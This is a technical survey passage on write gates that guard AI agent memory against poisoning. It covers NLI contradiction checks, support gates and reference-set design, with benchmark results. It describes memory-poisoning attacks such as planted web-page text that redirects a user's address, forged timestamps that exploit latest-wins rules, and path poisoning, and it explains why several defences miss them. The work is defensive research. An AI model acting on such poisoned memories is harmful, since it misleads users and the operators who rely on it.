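The gate first retrieves a few related reference statements, because comparing every claim with every statement would be slow and would raise more false alarms. The replies that Lewis and colleagues annotated contained 3.9 claims on average. Checking that many claims in both orders takes 78 classifier calls with ten reference statements and 3,900 with 500.

Most retrievers use embeddings, which reflect topic more than agreement. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents to support the opposite of their original claims. Embedding-based retrievers stayed near chance at telling the originals from the edited versions, while BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, did substantially better. This weakness does little harm at the retrieval step of a gate, because the search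 should still find the refund policy when a new claim contradicts it. But a similarity score can't replace the NLI step.

Some retrievers search for contradictions directly. *SparseCL* (2024) trains embeddings so that contradictory texts differ in only a few dimensions, then ranks texts by that property and by similarity. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) searches medical literature. It takes the top 1,000 BM25 results, splits them into sentences and keeps only those that match one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of". A model trained on medical NLI then classifies the remaining sentences. The negation filter wouldn't suit a policy gate because it would discard the refund policy, which contains no negation.

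A contradiction check can miss an error if retrieval doesn't find the statement it conflicts with. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, describe MOSAIC, a memory system that looks up each new item's nearest neighbours before storing it and prompts a language model to check each pair for conflict. They planted 50 errors in guidelines on high blood pressure, with no attacker involved. MOSAIC caught 33, and the best of six other memory systems caught 7. In about 60% of MOSAIC's misses, the conflicting statements were too far apart in memory for the neighbour search to connect them. The test counted only the planted errors, so it did not measure how many correct statements MOSAIC would flag.

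In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who wrote false facts into a memory shared by several debating agents. For each question, the system considered at most 40 stored facts, which included the planted contradiction for only 12 of 51 poisoned questions. That number rose to 27 with a limit of 100 facts and to 40 with a limit of 200. The search followed links outward from the names in the question and didn't rank facts by relevance, so a gate that searches with the candidate's own words should do better. Raising the limit in a gate would also increase the number of pairs that could trigger a false rejection.

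### Scoring both ways and choosing a response

Scoring each pair in both orders guards against classifiers that label the two orders differently. In *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), swapping the two texts in contradictory pairs made an early NLI model significantly less accurate. A version designed to treat both orders alike performed almost identically either way, but standard cross-encoders don't have that design.

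*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against poisoned search results, combines the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.52, while the maximum is 0.9. The geometric mean is high only when both orders indicate a conflict, so it produces fewer false alarms but more misses than the maximum.

A conflict with one policy is enough to fail the check, so the gate uses the claim's highest contradiction score across all reference statements. Averaging the scores would hide such a conflict. If a claim scores 0.97 against the refund policy and 0.02 against each of nine other statements, the average is only 0.115.

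How the gate should respond to a conflict depends on its purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists three options: overwrite the old memory, keep both with timestamps, or flag the conflict for a person. The first two suit honest updates, but they also put an attacker's statement into memory. A gate meant to stop poisoning must be able to reject a claim or at least delay it.

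Holding a claim for review makes sense when the score is high but both statements could be true. *Mental Model Management* (2026) advises against deleting a statement as soon as a conflict appears, because the conflicting statements may apply under different conditions. The claim "Staff could approve refunds up to $1,000 during last year's recall" might score 0.75 against the refund policy, although it describes a temporary exception that has ended. A reviewer could confirm the exception and add its dates.

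A held claim is harmless only while the agent can't retrieve it. The system tested in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) commits a write before checking it for contradictions in the background, so an agent could read the new statement before the check finishes. Lam and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement to avoid delays, since checking every update first could make an agent too slow for real-time use.

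Asking the user works for facts about the user, such as a new home address, but it works badly for the refund policy, because the person in the conversation may be the attacker or a customer with no authority over it. People also say yes out of habit, which the conditional-command attacks in MPBench exploit.

A system can also store both statements and show the agent that they conflict. Khan and colleagues compared this with passing on only the top-ranked statement. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 of 122 when the agents received both statements, along with who wrote each one and how much support it had. Their setup used three debating agents and a judge, and a single agent might weigh the conflict less well. The false statement also stays in memory, where a later task may use it.

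### Narrowing with NLI, deciding with a language model

In a two-stage gate, the trained classifier would flag the claim about the $900 refund, and a prompted language model would then decide whether to let it through based on the claim, the policy and any surrounding text. In the recall example, the language model could identify the exception as temporary and let the claim through.

Nakashima, Tamiya and Kakizaki of NEC (中島, 田宮 and 柿崎, 2026) tested this design on conflicting database records, with no attacker involved, in *意味的類似度と NLIによる候補絞り込みを用いた RAGデータベースのレコード間矛盾検知*. They had GPT-4o write a contradictory version of each of 250 Japanese documents, which gave them 500 records and 250 known conflicts. Checking every possible pair would have meant 124,750 comparisons, so they compared each record only with its five nearest neighbours by embedding.

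A Japanese BERT classifier then scored every pair of sentences across the two records. If the highest contradiction score reached 0.7, GPT-4o-mini received both records and answered yes or no.

| Method | Share of alarms correct | Share of conflicts found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, then language model | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Neighbours, then NLI, then language model | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

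These rates imply that adding the classifier removed roughly 140 of 440 false alarms, along with about 12 real conflicts. Across this and three other ways of choosing pairs, the classifier cut the text the language model processed to 64–68% of the original amount.

This modest reduction implies that the classifier was a weak filter. At most about a fifth of the neighbouring pairs could have been real conflicts, but about two-thirds of the text still reached the language model. Taking the maximum score over many sentence pairs probably contributed, because one mistakenly high score is enough to flag two long records.

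More than half of the final alarms were still wrong. A newer model than GPT-4o-mini would probably make fewer mistakes, but the test was unusually favourable because every record had a contradictory counterpart. In an agent's memory, where few candidates conflict with anything, false alarms would make up a larger share of the alarms.

Current language models may correct one of the classifier's worst faults, its high scores for unrelated text. When *Math Natural Language Inference* replaced the premise in 279 pairs with an unrelated true statement, all four models tested labelled essentially every hypothesis neutral. However, the claim about Harlow Dental never reaches the second stage, because its score of 0.22 is too low for the classifier to pass it on.

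### How pattern scanning differs

Another kind of write gate takes less compute because it looks for suspicious patterns in the candidate and doesn't compare its meaning with anything. Agent Memory Guard is an open-source example from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It screens every read and write for typical prompt-injection phrases, leaked passwords and personal data, changes to protected fields, unusually large entries and rapid repeated changes. It also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of fields that should never change. The operator's settings determine whether it allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks what it finds.

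Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a benchmark in which the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless entries, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. Two of the three misses were access keys slightly longer than the pattern allowed, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit.

The candidate entry "Staff can approve a $900 refund without a manager" is short and contains no injection phrase or password. It would pass the detectors that OWASP lists for version 0.2.2 of Agent Memory Guard unless it tried to overwrite a protected field, because none of them compares a candidate with a policy. The tool has since expanded, and its Product Hunt page, *Agent Memory Guard*, lists seven detection layers and detection based on machine learning.

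More elaborate screening also misses plainly worded false memories if it examines only the candidate. A pipeline in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 such memories. Khan and colleagues tried a gate that scored each candidate partly by whether the people and things it mentioned were already in memory. The gate rejected none of 122 poisoned writes, and only 3 after they made three repairs to it. All the false statements mentioned only things already in memory, compared with 53% of the correct answers. Khan and colleagues concluded that the useful information comes from comparing a candidate with the stored fact it disputes.

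Pattern scanning catches things a conflict gate can't, such as a bare command or a change someone makes directly in the store. It is also fast enough to run first on everything. An operator could also use the fingerprints to protect the reference statements, because an attacker who can edit those statements controls the conflict gate. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, described its rule-based detectors to Help Net Security as "a first layer".

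### The premises behind the protection

A conflict gate stops a poisoned memory only if the first four of these premises hold, and it is usable only if the fifth also holds.

1. A conflicting reference statement exists. If the shop had never written down its $500 rule, even the claim about the $900 refund would be neutral towards everything on file.

2. The gate retrieves that statement. Most of MOSAIC's misses came from failures at this step.

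3. The classifier recognises the conflict. About 40% of MOSAIC's misses were wrong numbers within a plausible range, which its language model didn't identify as contradictions.

4. The rule sides with the right statement. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that archives the older of two conflicting memories and keeps the newer. In its worked example, the agent ends up answering that Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *The Fairly OddParents*, which the benchmark counts as correct. Watsuki actually drew the manga *Rurouni Kenshin*. Under this rule, an attacker only has to write last.

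5. The false rejections are tolerable. In one test by Sunil and colleagues, a gate based on trust scores kept all the poison out by rejecting all 23 candidates, which left the agent with an empty memory. A conflict gate can fail in a similar way if it blocks every honest change, such as a user's new address.

RADAR provides some evidence on the third premise with an attacker present, but it runs when a system answers a question, not when an agent writes a memory. It uses a DeBERTa classifier to compare the answers that different documents support, and keeps a consistent set. When the top-ranked of ten documents contained an injected instruction, attack success was 74% without a defence and 11% with RADAR. However, when Chen, Lyu and colleagues gave each NLI output a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one, attack success rose only to 18%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come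 from unpoisoned documents outnumbering the poisoned one, and a gate that has only one relevant policy to compare a write against lacks such a majority.

Failures at the first four steps compound. The chance that the gate stops a given piece of poison is

P(reference exists) × P(retrieved, if it exists) × P(recognised, if retrieved) × P(right side, if recognised).

If each of these is 90%, the gate stops 66% of the poison and admits 34%.

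Those false admissions add up over time. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) proves that with any fixed rate of false admission above zero, the chance that memory contains at least one error approaches certainty as writes continue. The theorem concerns errors in documents, but the same arithmetic applies to poison. If a share p of candidates is poisoned, the gate admits a share a of those, and writes are independent, then the chance of at least one false admission after k writes is

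1 − (1 − pa)^k.

If 1% of candidate writes are poisoned and the gate admits 34% of those, the chance of admitting at least one poisoned write in 500 candidates is 82%. A gate that admits 3.4% lowers that chance to 16%, but it still rises as more writes are screened. An operator therefore also needs a way to undo a bad write, such as the snapshots that Agent Memory Guard takes of the memory store.

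## Which stored statements may block a new one

When a candidate contradicts a reference statement, the contradiction label doesn't determine which of the two a conflict gate should keep. That depends mostly on who could have written the reference statement. An operator can draw reference statements from its own policies, facts the user has confirmed, or the ordinary memories the agent has accumulated.

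| Reference set | Who can change it | What a contradiction suggests | Effect if it is already poisoned | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policies | The operator's administrators | An attack, a misunderstanding or an outdated copy of the policy | The gate blocks the true rule for every user | Reject the candidate |
| User-confirmed facts | The user, or someone who tricks the user into confirming | A change in the user's life, or an attack | The gate protects the false fact until the user corrects it | Ask the user |
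| Accumulated memories | Anyone whose text reaches the agent | An update, an attack or an old mistake | The gate blocks the truth and admits falsehoods that agree with the poison | Hold the candidate, or keep both and mark the conflict |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a perfect classifier checks 1,000 candidates, including two attacks that contradict a reference statement. If the reference statements are company policy, honest candidates rarely contradict them. Perhaps one does, so two of the three alarms are attacks. If the reference statements are the agent's accumulated memories, 40 honest candidates might contradict them, because people's jobs, plans and tastes change all the time. Only 2 of the 42 alarms, about 5%, are then attacks, and a gate that rejects on every alarm mostly blocks honest updates.

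### Policies written by the operator

An outsider who can email the agent usually can't edit the company's policies, so policies are the safest reference set and the only one where outright rejection is a reasonable default. *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a memory system with a similar division of permissions. Administrators set the rules for classifying and keeping memories, and logged-in users can edit only their own facts.

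The gate's copy of a policy can still be wrong. If the shop raises its refund limit from $500 to $1,000 and nobody updates the reference statement, the gate will block correct notes about the new limit. An attacker who gets into the policy store can cause the same error deliberately, affecting every user whose agent relies on that store. The gate also examines only new writes, so when the operator adds a policy, they have to check the agent's existing memories separately.

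Policies can also contradict each other. Sami and colleagues ran CLASH, their system for finding contradictory clauses, on real rulebooks and confirmed five existing contradictions. Three were in the University of South Florida's personnel rules and two were in the US Defense Department's policies for civilian staff. One university policy requires people to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", while another names the "Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form" for the same report. A gate with both policies in its reference set could reject a memory that named either form.

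An operator should therefore look for such conflicts before using a rulebook as a reference set. CLASH does this in two stages to avoid fully checking every pair, since 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. It first retrieves the clauses most similar to each clause and has a small language model discard pairs that are unlikely to conflict. A second model then judges the remaining pairs.

Clauses taken out of their documents are hard to match. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing. CLASH has a language model write one sentence of context for each clause, for example that it concerns vacation requests, and adds this sentence to the clause before computing the embedding. The table shows how often the search found a correct clause at four retrieval depths for the planted test clauses described earlier, which were not attacks.

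| Clauses retrieved | Local government: clause alone | Local government: with context | University: clause alone | University: with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 60% | 66% | 94% |
| 10 | 69% | 73% | 74% | 96% |
| 20 | 80% | 81% | 74% | 98% |
| 50 | 87% | 92% | 76% | 100% |

In the local-government results, a search that returned five clauses missed 40% of the conflicts, even with added context. A memory gate that compares each candidate with only five or ten policies may also miss many conflicts. Retrieving more clauses catches more conflicts but raises more false alarms.

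To improve the search without increasing its depth, CLASH has a language model write a sentence that would contradict the clause being checked, and ranks the retrieved clauses partly by their similarity to that sentence. This raised recall at a depth of 20 from 81% to 88% on the local-government rules. In the refund example, the model would contradict "Staff can approve a $900 refund without a manager" by writing that a manager must approve it, which is close to the wording of the real policy.

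In the second stage, GPT-5.1 with the surrounding text achieved an F1 of 0.84 on the local-government rules and 0.87 on the university's, against 0.61 and 0.47 for the trained DeBERTa classifier. (According to the paper's abstract, NLI reached at most 0.34, which doesn't match these results.) Because DeBERTa judged only preselected pairs, its scores don't show how it would do alone on a whole rulebook.

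A third test used 52 confidentiality agreements in which human annotators had labelled contradictions. DeBERTa found 212 of the 409 contradictions and raised 664 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33. GPT-5.1 found 333 with 3 false alarms (0.89), and the best model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached 0.92. DeBERTa's task was harder because it scored every clause, while the language models judged only preselected ones. A larger DeBERTa model trained on more NLI data scored about the same, at 0.34.

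On the local-government rules, the language models found 82–94% of contradictions within a document but only 55–59% of those between documents. For the between-document cases, Sami and colleagues had rewritten each planted clause to match the vocabulary of the policy it was added to, so its wording differed from that of the clause it contradicted. A memory written after an email exchange will also differ in wording from the policy it contradicts, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for a gate.

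### Facts the user has confirmed

Company policies don't cover the user's address or allergies. For those, the best reference statements are ones the user has explicitly confirmed, for instance by approving "My home address is 12 Mill Lane" on a settings page. An outsider then has to deceive the user as well as the agent. People do approve statements without reading them, so the approval request should show the exact statement and where it came from.

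Ding and Wu (2026) argue in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* that a fact confirmed across many interactions should be harder to overwrite than one mentioned once, though strong, reliable evidence should still be able to change it. The idea comes from research on human memory, where well-practised associations resist disruption. In an agent's memory, this rule works only if the system counts confirmations by the user rather than mentions, because an attacker could otherwise strengthen a false fact by repeating it, as the salience-driven attacks in MPBench do.

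If a false fact gets into this set, the gate will flag the true one when it arrives. But when the agent asks the user whether to replace an address she never gave, she can correct the record, because she knows where she lives, and she will know that something went wrong. Nobody is as well placed to notice a false memory about, say, a supplier's billing arrangements.

### Accumulated memories and the order of arrival

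Almost anyone can affect the agent's accumulated memories, because the agent writes them from emails, web pages, tool results and its own summaries. If all these memories count as reference statements, the first one on a subject can block every later statement that contradicts it. The defence then protects a false statement that an attacker plants before the true one is stored, as in the earlier example of the supplier's account number.

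Comparing a candidate with many memories instead of one doesn't solve this if the errors came early. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write their conclusions into a store, read them back later and never delete anything. The study involved no attacker and no NLI classifier. One safeguard they tried was a gate that admitted a record if it was consistent with the existing ones. The gate reinforced the existing majority, and when most records were false, the false share of the store rose to about 99% with every model they tested.

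They also found that, with a limited supply of verified records, it mattered more when the records were added than how many there were. The first few steps largely determined whether a store ended up mostly true or mostly false. An operator with limited time for review should therefore spend it on a new agent's first memories.

Removing duplicates can hide the same problem. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested Mem0 in a memory shared by several agents. Mem0 rejected no false candidates, and most of the statements it merged as duplicates were false and matched false beliefs already in memory. A-MemGuard, a defence that checks for inconsistent reasoning, rejected between 0% and 18% of the false candidates, depending on the model.

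An attacker may not need to add a false statement. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, includes a class of attack called path poisoning, which keeps the agent's experiences the same but changes the path by which the agent consolidates them into memory. A gate that compares each new statement with those already stored could block different statements depending on the order in which they arrive.

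Cleaning up a poisoned set takes more than deleting the false entry, because the gate may have rejected true statements that contradicted it and admitted false ones that agreed with it. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as a failure if the correction doesn't take effect or if it removes harmless memories along with the malicious ones. A log of which reference statement blocked each candidate would let an operator find the candidates that the false entry blocked and check them again.

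### A user who moves house

Suppose Maya's assistant has stored "Maya lives in Leeds". If she tells it that she has moved to Bristol, the memory writer proposes "Maya lives in Bristol". The memory writer proposes the same statement if she asks the assistant to summarise a web page where an attacker, trying to redirect her parcels, has hidden a sentence saying that she has moved to Bristol.

Both versions get the same contradiction score, so no threshold can admit the honest update and reject the attack. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help either, because "contradiction" is the correct label in both cases.

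Some defences nevertheless treat the contradiction as evidence of an attack. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) lists "content contradicting established facts" among the signs that a malicious agent is writing to shared memory. Maya's honest message would show the same sign. Refusing all changes is too strict. Gao and colleagues tested a control that rejected every write, and it stopped every attack, but the agent got only 2.2% of tasks right when they depended on a legitimate update.

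Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build a test around this dilemma in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*. They point out that researchers usually test honest updates and attacks separately, so an agent can do well on updates by storing everything, or on attacks by never changing a stored fact.

The test covers ordinary questions, questions about facts that have changed, and questions an attacker has targeted. The agent scores a point only if it answers correctly and the memories chosen for the answer include all the evidence needed, up to date and free of poison. The attacker could plant text in web pages, search results and tool outputs but couldn't write to memory directly or adapt to the defence. Each system used Qwen3-4B, a small model, to manage its memory, and none used an NLI classifier.

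| Memory manager | Ordinary questions | Changed facts | Attacked questions | Attacked questions with poison among the chosen memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 40.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 92.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 70.2% |
| A-Mem | 50.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on changes and attacks | 57.3% | 28.5% | 34.0% | 59.6% |

A-MemGuard raised the score on attacked questions from 5.0% to 21.3% but lowered it on ordinary questions from 40.6% to 33.3%, because it also dropped valid memories that looked inconsistent. Only the trained manager improved on the untrained model in all three categories. Its results are still poor, and there were only 47 attacked questions.

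The training gave the manager information that a contradiction check doesn't use. Each stored memory carried its source and date, and some training examples came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether a person reported a change in her own life or someone else reported it for her. Zhao and colleagues count a change as honest only if the person it concerns reports it. By that definition, Maya's own message qualifies but the sentence on the web page doesn't, even though both produce the same candidate.

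They also train the manager to keep the old fact and add an end date. Maya's memory would then record that she lived in Leeds until March and has lived in Bristol since. These statements don't contradict each other, and the agent can still answer questions about where she used to live. If the report of the move turns out to be false, the old address can be restored. But dating the entries doesn't show whether the move happened, so the gate still needs a basis for accepting the report.

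Ding and Wu tested the same balance without an attacker. They gave six memory systems 56 short histories, some with valid updates and others with unreliable challenges such as rumours or an assistant's mistaken statements. A-Mem answered 91% of questions correctly when it should have accepted an update and 86% when it should have kept the old fact. Mem0 answered 29% and 55% correctly.

A-Mem did well here despite failing completely to keep out poison in the other test, probably because it never deletes a note. The model that answers the question therefore receives both the old statement and the new one and can work out which to believe. In the attacked cases of Zhao and colleagues' test, the answering model was still right 66% of the time with A-Mem's poisoned memories. When Ding and Wu replaced the answering model, Gemini 3 Flash, with the weaker Qwen3-32B, A-Mem's overall accuracy fell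 from 88% to 73%. An operator who relies on the answering model in this way postpones the decision about which statement to believe until the memory is used.

### Letting the newer statement win

Many memory systems handle Maya's move by replacing the old memory whenever a new one contradicts it. Chen, Lau and Frermann describe one of the more careful versions in *CIG* (April 2026). They built it to measure how much each contribution to a public debate adds to what the group knows, and they didn't test it against attackers.

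Their system splits what a speaker says into claims and retrieves similar claims from memory. It then prompts GPT-5-mini to act as an NLI judge, comparing each pair in both directions. A fixed table turns the result into an action:

- If the new claim repeats an old one or says less, the system ignores it.
- If it adds detail, the system merges the two.
- If it contradicts the old claim, the system replaces the old claim.
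- If it is unrelated, the system stores it as a new claim.

The system can replace a claim, or merge it with another, only when both come from the same speaker. When another participant disagrees, it keeps both claims, each with its speaker's name. For example, "I have a black cat" replaces the same person's earlier "I have a white cat", but another participant's claim about the cat's colour does not.

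For an agent's memory, the same-speaker rule would improve on plain replacement. The sentence on the web page couldn't overwrite Maya's address if the system recorded the page as its speaker. But the protection depends on recording the speaker correctly. If Maya clicks a link that fills in a prompt, or the memory writer turns the page's text into a statement by her, the attacker's claim is stored under her name. Detecting the contradiction then triggers the replacement of her true statement, so the attacker doesn't need to evade the check.

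Careless extraction can cause the same damage. The CIG system removes hedges before comparing claims, so "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes a statement that the cost is too high. A personal assistant that did this to "I may be moving to Bristol" could replace Maya's address before she had decided to move.

In NeuSymMS, an unsupported statement can replace a stored one without any attacker. The system allows only one value for where a user lives, and by default the latest value wins. It detects the conflict by comparing strings, not with NLI. In the example that Sultan and colleagues use to explain the design, a user who lives in Menlo Park says, "I just started a new job at Google in Mountain View." The language model extracts a new employer and also a new home in Mountain View, though the user never mentioned moving. The rules then retract Menlo Park and store Mountain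 View as a long-term fact. Sultan and colleagues present this as the system working correctly, and they haven't yet evaluated the system. It marks old facts as inactive instead of erasing them, so the user could get the old address back.

Suppose each statement on a subject comes from an attacker with probability p, independently of the others. A rule that always keeps the first statement (earliest-wins) and a rule that always keeps the last (latest-wins) then both leave a false statement in memory with probability p. The error is permanent under earliest-wins, whereas the next honest statement corrects it under latest-wins. But under latest-wins, attackers can write just before the agent needs the information, and an honest correction may not follow soon, because people seldom repeat facts such as their address without a reason.

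Recency can mislead a system that is choosing between conflicting statements. In a November 2026 study of a memory shared by debating agents, Khan and colleagues dated each planted falsehood 30 days after the true statement, as an attacker who controls the timestamps could. In one comparison, when their system used recency as a main criterion for ranking conflicting statements, its choices scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the correct answer. Without recency, they scored 0.39.

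### Comparing a candidate with the statement it disputes

The same study included the write gate described earlier, which rejected none of 122 poisoned writes, and only 3 after repairs. Its failure shows why a gate needs to look at the incumbent, the stored statement that a candidate would replace. The gate was not an NLI classifier and made no language-model calls. It scored what Khan and colleagues call groundedness, meaning how well a candidate fits with what is already in memory. The memory was a graph of people and things joined by relations, and the gate gave each candidate a trust score:

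ρ = c × (w₁g + w₂b + w₃κ) × (1 − γ)

Here c is the writer's credibility, g measures whether both things in the statement are already in the graph, b measures how closely the graph connects them, and κ measures whether the relation suits them. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts, and γ is a penalty for contradicting a stored fact. The gate admitted a candidate if its score was at least the median score of the candidates already admitted.

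Two of the three repairs had no effect. One rescored the stored facts against the complete graph, and the other compared statements that replace something only with other such statements. The third made the penalty depend on the trust score of the fact already stored, and it accounted for all 3 rejections. It was also the only repair to use information about the particular fact under dispute.

The attack succeeded because it used familiar names. If memory already contains Maya, her manager Priya and a colleague called Tom, then "Maya's manager is Tom" connects names already in the graph. A true statement about someone new, such as "Maya's landlord is Mr Okafor", scores lower. After the repairs, the planted statements scored about 0.44 and truthful restatements of stored facts about 0.83, both above the threshold of 0.20. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two groups, but restatements add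 nothing to memory, and a gate that admitted little else would keep out most new information.

The gate also did harm when it admitted a statement that conflicted with a stored one, because it then marked the stored one as no longer valid. Over the 122 attacks, it did this 123 times, sometimes to true statements, and rejected only 3 candidates. With the gate on, the agents' answers were less accurate (F1 fell by 0.075), and successful attacks rose from 7 to 9, a difference too small to mean much.

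Comparing the new statement with the stored one would have shown that memory already named Priya as Maya's manager. The system could then check who made each statement, when, and whether anyone else supported it. An NLI classifier can recognise that "Maya's manager is Tom" and "Maya reports to Priya" conflict despite their different wording, but it can't tell whether the new statement is false or Maya really has a new manager. Until the system has a better reason to prefer one statement, invalidating the entry naming Priya is as much a guess as rejecting the one naming Tom.

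## Admitting only statements that have support

An alternative is a support gate, which admits a new statement only when a reference statement or source supports it. The candidate's highest entailment probability across the reference statements must reach the threshold. Neutral pairs fail this test, so a support gate blocks the claim about Harlow Dental's pre-approval, which the conflict gate stored.

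| Claim | Label against the refund policy | Conflict gate | Support gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can approve a $900 refund without a manager. | Contradiction | Reject | Reject |
| Harlow Dental has pre-approval for refunds up to $2,000. | Neutral | Store | Reject |
| Harlow Dental's last order arrived damaged. | Neutral | Store | Reject |
| A manager has to sign off on any refund over $500. | Entailment | Store | Store |

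The support gate also blocks the harmless claim about the damaged order, which the shop would want its agent to remember. If the only reference statements are policies, the agent can store only what those policies already imply. Designers therefore usually compare a candidate with the conversation, document or tool result that the memory writer took it from.

### Checking a memory against its source

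In *Beyond Static Summarization*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a check with a trained NLI classifier, roberta-large-mnli. Their system, ProMem, matches each draft memory to the most relevant turn of the conversation and keeps the memory if that turn entails it. If the turn contradicts the memory or is neutral towards it, a language model splits the memory into single facts, and the classifier checks each one against the same turn. A language model then corrects or discards any fact that is still labelled neutral or contradictory.

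On HaluMem, a benchmark that measures errors in agent memory when there is no attacker, 94.7% of ProMem's entries were correct, compared with 86.3% for Mem0 and 93.3% for the best competing system. These systems also extract memories differently, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the classifier.

What counts as support can be unclear. Someone who hikes every weekend probably enjoys hiking, but it doesn't follow that she values self-reliance. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) had a language model judge 4,715 candidate memories about 100 invented people, again with no attacker. It found support for 77.9% of the statements about values and beliefs and 96.2% of the others. On a subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for 84.0% of the value statements and GPT-5 for only 62.4%, although the two nearly agreed on everything else. Changing the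 judging model may therefore change which beliefs the agent attributes to its user.

### ConsistencyGate: an average of five scores

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, use a prompted language model instead of an NLI classifier. The model receives a candidate and some evidence, and rates the support from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), with 0.5 for partial or ambiguous support. The gate collects K ratings and averages them:

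p̂ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

It admits the candidate if p̂ is at least the threshold τ. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Ratings of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 average exactly 0.7, so a candidate with those ratings is admitted.

They tested the gate on three benchmarks in which half the candidates are false. Two of them, LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam, use existing collections of long conversations. For each of the 50 facts in the first and 41 in the second, a language model wrote a false version with one detail changed, such as "Caroline moved from Germany" when she moved from Sweden. The third, MemContam, has 1,000 correct and 1,000 false statements about five short invented texts. No attacker adapted the false statements in any of the three benchmarks to get past the gate.

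The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B. Contamination is the share of admitted statements that are false. Without a gate, it was 50% on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Contamination with the gate | Correct facts admitted | False statements admitted (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam | 34.1% | 58% | about 15 of 50 (30%) |
| MSC-Contam | 36.7% | 93% | about 22 of 41 (54%) |
| MemContam | 1.2% | 100% | about 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |

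The last column follows from the other two. If the gate admits T correct statements and F false ones, contamination is F / (T + F), so

F = T × contamination / (1 − contamination).

On LoCoMo-Contam, T is 58% of 50, or 29, and F is 29 × 0.341 / 0.659, or 15. The first two benchmarks have similar contamination rates, but the gate rejected 42% of the correct facts on LoCoMo-Contam, while on MSC-Contam it kept nearly all the correct facts and admitted more than half of the false statements.

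Zhang and Li first put the correct version of every fact directly into memory, where the gate looked for its evidence. This should have made it easier both to admit correct statements and to reject false ones. On LoCoMo-Contam, the gate still rejected 21 correct statements that memory already supported and admitted 15 false ones although memory held the true version. One reason for the wrong rejections is that the model often missed support that was indirect or part of a longer sentence. Some of the false admissions were less serious than they look. In one case, the planted error was the date of a dance class, which the memory writer had left out.

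MemContam was much easier. Some of its false statements ended with the words "which is incorrect". Zhang and Li call the result an upper bound and rely on the conversation benchmarks for realistic figures.

Other models did better on the conversations but still admitted many false statements. By the same calculation, Gemma 4 31B admitted about 7 of 50 false statements on LoCoMo-Contam and 14 of 41 on MSC-Contam. Llama 3.3 70B admitted about 8 and 18, and Llama 4 Scout about 11 and 26. Gemma and Scout used a threshold that rises as memory fills up, so the comparison between models isn't exact. All four models rejected between 32% and 48% of the correct facts on LoCoMo-Contam.

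Zhang and Li also varied the threshold, but only on MemContam. The table shows contamination with five ratings per candidate.

| Model | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.89% | 5.48% | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.38% | 3.38% | 1.57% | 1.57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3% | 14.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

For three of the models, most of the improvement comes from raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, probably because they gave many false statements the middle rating of 0.5, which a threshold of 0.5 still admits. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 changes almost nothing, because few scores fall in between. Scores on long conversations are more spread out, so 0.7 may not be a natural cut-off there.

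Taking more ratings helped little, probably because a model that misreads the evidence once tends to misread it again. Going from one rating to ten lowered Qwen's contamination from 6.9% to 5.6% and changed the other models' contamination by at most half a percentage point.

Five ratings took 260 to 363 milliseconds per candidate, depending on the model. A faster variant asks one yes-or-no question and uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

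p̂ = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

This took 23 to 28 milliseconds and did at least as well as the recommended setting on MemContam. On LoCoMo-Contam, it did worse than five ratings with every model. With Qwen, for example, contamination was 40.0% instead of 34.1%.

### When the attacker wrote the source

Checking a memory against its source can catch details that the memory writer invented. It would block the new home in Mountain View that NeuSymMS extracted from a remark about a new job. But it offers no protection when the source itself is false. Suppose Harlow Dental's email falsely says that the practice has pre-approval for refunds up to $2,000. A memory that repeats this claim scores higher the more plainly the email states it, and even a perfect support gate admits the memory because the email entails it.

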